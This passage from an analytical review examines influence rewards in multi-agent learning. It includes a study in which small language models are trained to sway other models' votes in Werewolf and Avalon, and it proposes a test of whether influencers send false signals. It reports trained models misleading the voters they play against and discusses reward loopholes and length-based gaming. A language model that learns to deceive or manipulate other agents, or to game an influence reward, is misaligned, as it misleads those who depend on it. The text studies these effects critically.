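| 8 | 2.303 | 2.303 |

The excess is at most 0.022, about 3% of the 0.693 that a listener with two actions could reach. The misleading match between the senders' symbols and their own later actions also appeared when Lowe and colleagues let agents play repeatedly and remember the previous five rounds. With two actions per player, the match was 0.169 with real messages and 0.195 with random ones.

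In *Cleanup* and *Harvest*, Jaques and colleagues measured coordination by pooling all time steps and checking how well one agent's symbol predicts another's next action. Lowe and colleagues give an example in which this measure is zero even though the listener uses every message. One agent always announces its move truthfully, and the other picks the best reply, which depends on payoffs that change every round. Over many rounds, each reply follows each announcement equally often, so the announcements don't predict the replies in the pooled data. The low pooled scores in *Cleanup* and *Harvest* are therefore poor evidence that listeners ignored most messages.

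Intervening on messages does not show whether they are useful. The causal influence of communication is nearly the same quantity as the influence reward, so a high causal influence score from agents trained on that reward confirms only that training worked. Lowe and colleagues list a high score as evidence of positive listening but not of positive signaling. Lazaridou and Baroni's survey goes further and treats it as sufficient for communication. A listener that follows a coin flip in the apple example is a counterexample, because it responds fully to messages that carry no information.

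The test can also miss real influence, because it weights each message by the probability that the sender would send it given what the sender sees. This makes little difference in the games of Lowe and colleagues, where both agents see the payoffs. In the apple example, however, an honest influencer would score no better than one that the listener ignores, for the same reason that the influence reward drops to zero when the weights come from the influencer's view.

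Influence rewards can also be unreliable when they are estimated from limited data. Fernando and colleagues calculate their rewards from counts of recent events, and they add artificial counts to every category because the reward is otherwise extremely sensitive to rare events. They note that this sensitivity can considerably affect what the agents learn. Small samples also make unrelated variables look related. Two unrelated variables with eight values each will show an average mutual information of roughly 0.25 nats after 100 observations, although the true value is zero. An influence reward based on such an estimate can reward chance patterns even if the listener ignores the influencer.

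### Language models rewarded for moving votes

Researchers have recently rewarded language models for changing other models' decisions. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained five small open models on games in which players have hidden roles and vote after a discussion.

In one task, the trained model plays the Minion in *One Night Werewolf*. The Minion knows which player is the werewolf and wins if the others vote for someone else. The model chooses a player to accuse, and its reward depends on how many of the others vote for that player while sparing the werewolf. In a second task, based on *Avalon*, the other players vote on a proposed team, read the trained model's message and vote again. The reward depends on whether the second vote goes the intended way, plus an extra amount for votes that moved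 in that direction.

The table gives the change from the first 20 to the last 20 training steps. Zhang and colleagues report these changes as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points.

| Model | Votes for the accused player | Werewolf side's wins | Team votes that went as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +48.0 | +16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +16.5 | +21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +5.8 | +18.1 |
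| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +6.1 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +4.1 | +10.6 |

Unlike the reward in *Cleanup*, these rewards specify a direction of influence. A message that scattered the votes unpredictably would earn the Minion little, so the design removes most of the incentive for noise but leaves the incentive to mislead. The voters who follow the Minion lose, and they are pretrained models that do not learn from their losses. The first column therefore shows trained influence that harms its targets, although misleading them is the Minion's role in the game and did not require exploiting a flaw in the reward.

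The first task has a possible loophole. Since the Minion picks its own target, it can raise its score by accusing whoever the others already suspect, which takes good prediction but no influence. The 48-point rise in wins for DeepSeek-7B suggests that its messages changed votes, but the gains of 2 to 6 points are small enough for prediction to explain. The second task guards against this loophole by comparing votes before and after the message.

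Longer messages are another possible sign of gaming. Qwen2.5-7B wrote longer messages in all four of its repeated runs of the Minion task. But DeepSeek-7B gained more with a moderate increase in length, and in the second task it improved while writing less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that length may be one way some models gain influence, but that it does not explain the overall pattern.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed only the models' instructions, without any training. They asked models on the villagers' side of *Werewolf* to plan how to influence others, to keep explicit beliefs about who the werewolves were, or both. Planning influence without tracking beliefs reduced Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21% to 12%, while doing both raised it to 34%. The other four models won slightly to moderately more often with influence planning alone. If each figure comes from 100 games,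 Qwen3-4B's drop is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance.

The final system provides better evidence that influence needs accurate beliefs. Zhang and colleagues trained it on both skills and tested it against nine opposing models. Across these opponents, its win rate had a correlation of 0.91 with how accurately it identified hidden roles, but only 0.49 with how often others followed its votes. Nine opponents is a small sample, but the difference fits the paper's warning that a reward for persuasion may increase influence without making beliefs more accurate.

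The trained models still made repetitive accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly. No evidence links this seemingly erratic behavior to the influence part of the reward, which was combined with a reward for identifying roles correctly. The results are also provisional, since one of the preprint's learning curves is still labeled a placeholder.

### A direct test

No known published experiment has let an influencer choose between a useful signal and pure noise and recorded which one the listener followed. The secret-room maze came closest, because plain influence rewarded useless doors as much as useful ones, but the doors were not random. In the rescue game, agents settled for inferior targets, which is a different failure.

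A direct test could use the apple example, or a version of *Cleanup* in which only the influencer sees the apple patch. The influencer would also see a cue unrelated to the apples, such as a random number between 0 and 1 that changes every round. The experimenter would measure *apple tracking*, the mutual information between the apple's presence and the listener's move. They would also measure *cue tracking*, the mutual information between the cue and the listener's move, given whether there is an apple. Cue tracking would be zero if the listener received only useful information.

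If the listener always follows the signals, the influencer shares its payoff, and the weights on alternative signals come from the listener's view, the theory predicts that the influencer would use the cue to decide when to send a false red.

| Influence weight ÷ task weight | Apple tracking | Cue tracking | Listener's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.325 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
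| 1.0 | 0.148 | 0.435 | 0.83 |
| Influence reward only | 0.075 | 0.618 | 0.60 |

The experimenter would repeat each row with a listener that keeps learning. In the first two rows, the listener still earns more by following the signals than the 0.90 it earns by ignoring them, so learning should change nothing. In the last two rows, the listener should stop following unless the influencer holds back. Cue tracking should then settle at 0.314 or less. The row with a ratio of 0.6 matters most, because Jaques and colleagues' argument and the arithmetic lead to different predictions there. If cue tracking stayed near zero with a learning listener at that ratio, noise would be less of a threat in practice than the arithmetic suggests.

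Several details would decide whether the results could be trusted:

- The experimenter should change the cue and replay the same round with the apple, the listener's view and its memory held fixed. Correlation alone could mislead, as it did in the games of Lowe and colleagues.
- If the implementation takes its weights from the influencer's own probabilities, following the cue earns nothing, because the influencer can see it. Noise would then come from the influencer's random choices. The experimenter should therefore also measure how much of the listener's behavior depends on signals that neither the apple nor the cue explains.
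- A comparison group should have the same networks and an influence weight of zero, since learning algorithms add some randomness anyway.
- The experimenter should choose settings on one group of seeds, report results on another and keep the failed runs.

The doorway example would be a physical version, with the cue indicating which door the influencer should take. The listener cannot safely ignore the influencer in a doorway, so cue tracking should persist however long the listener learns. The harm would be the 0.1 that the listener loses per crossing by waiting.
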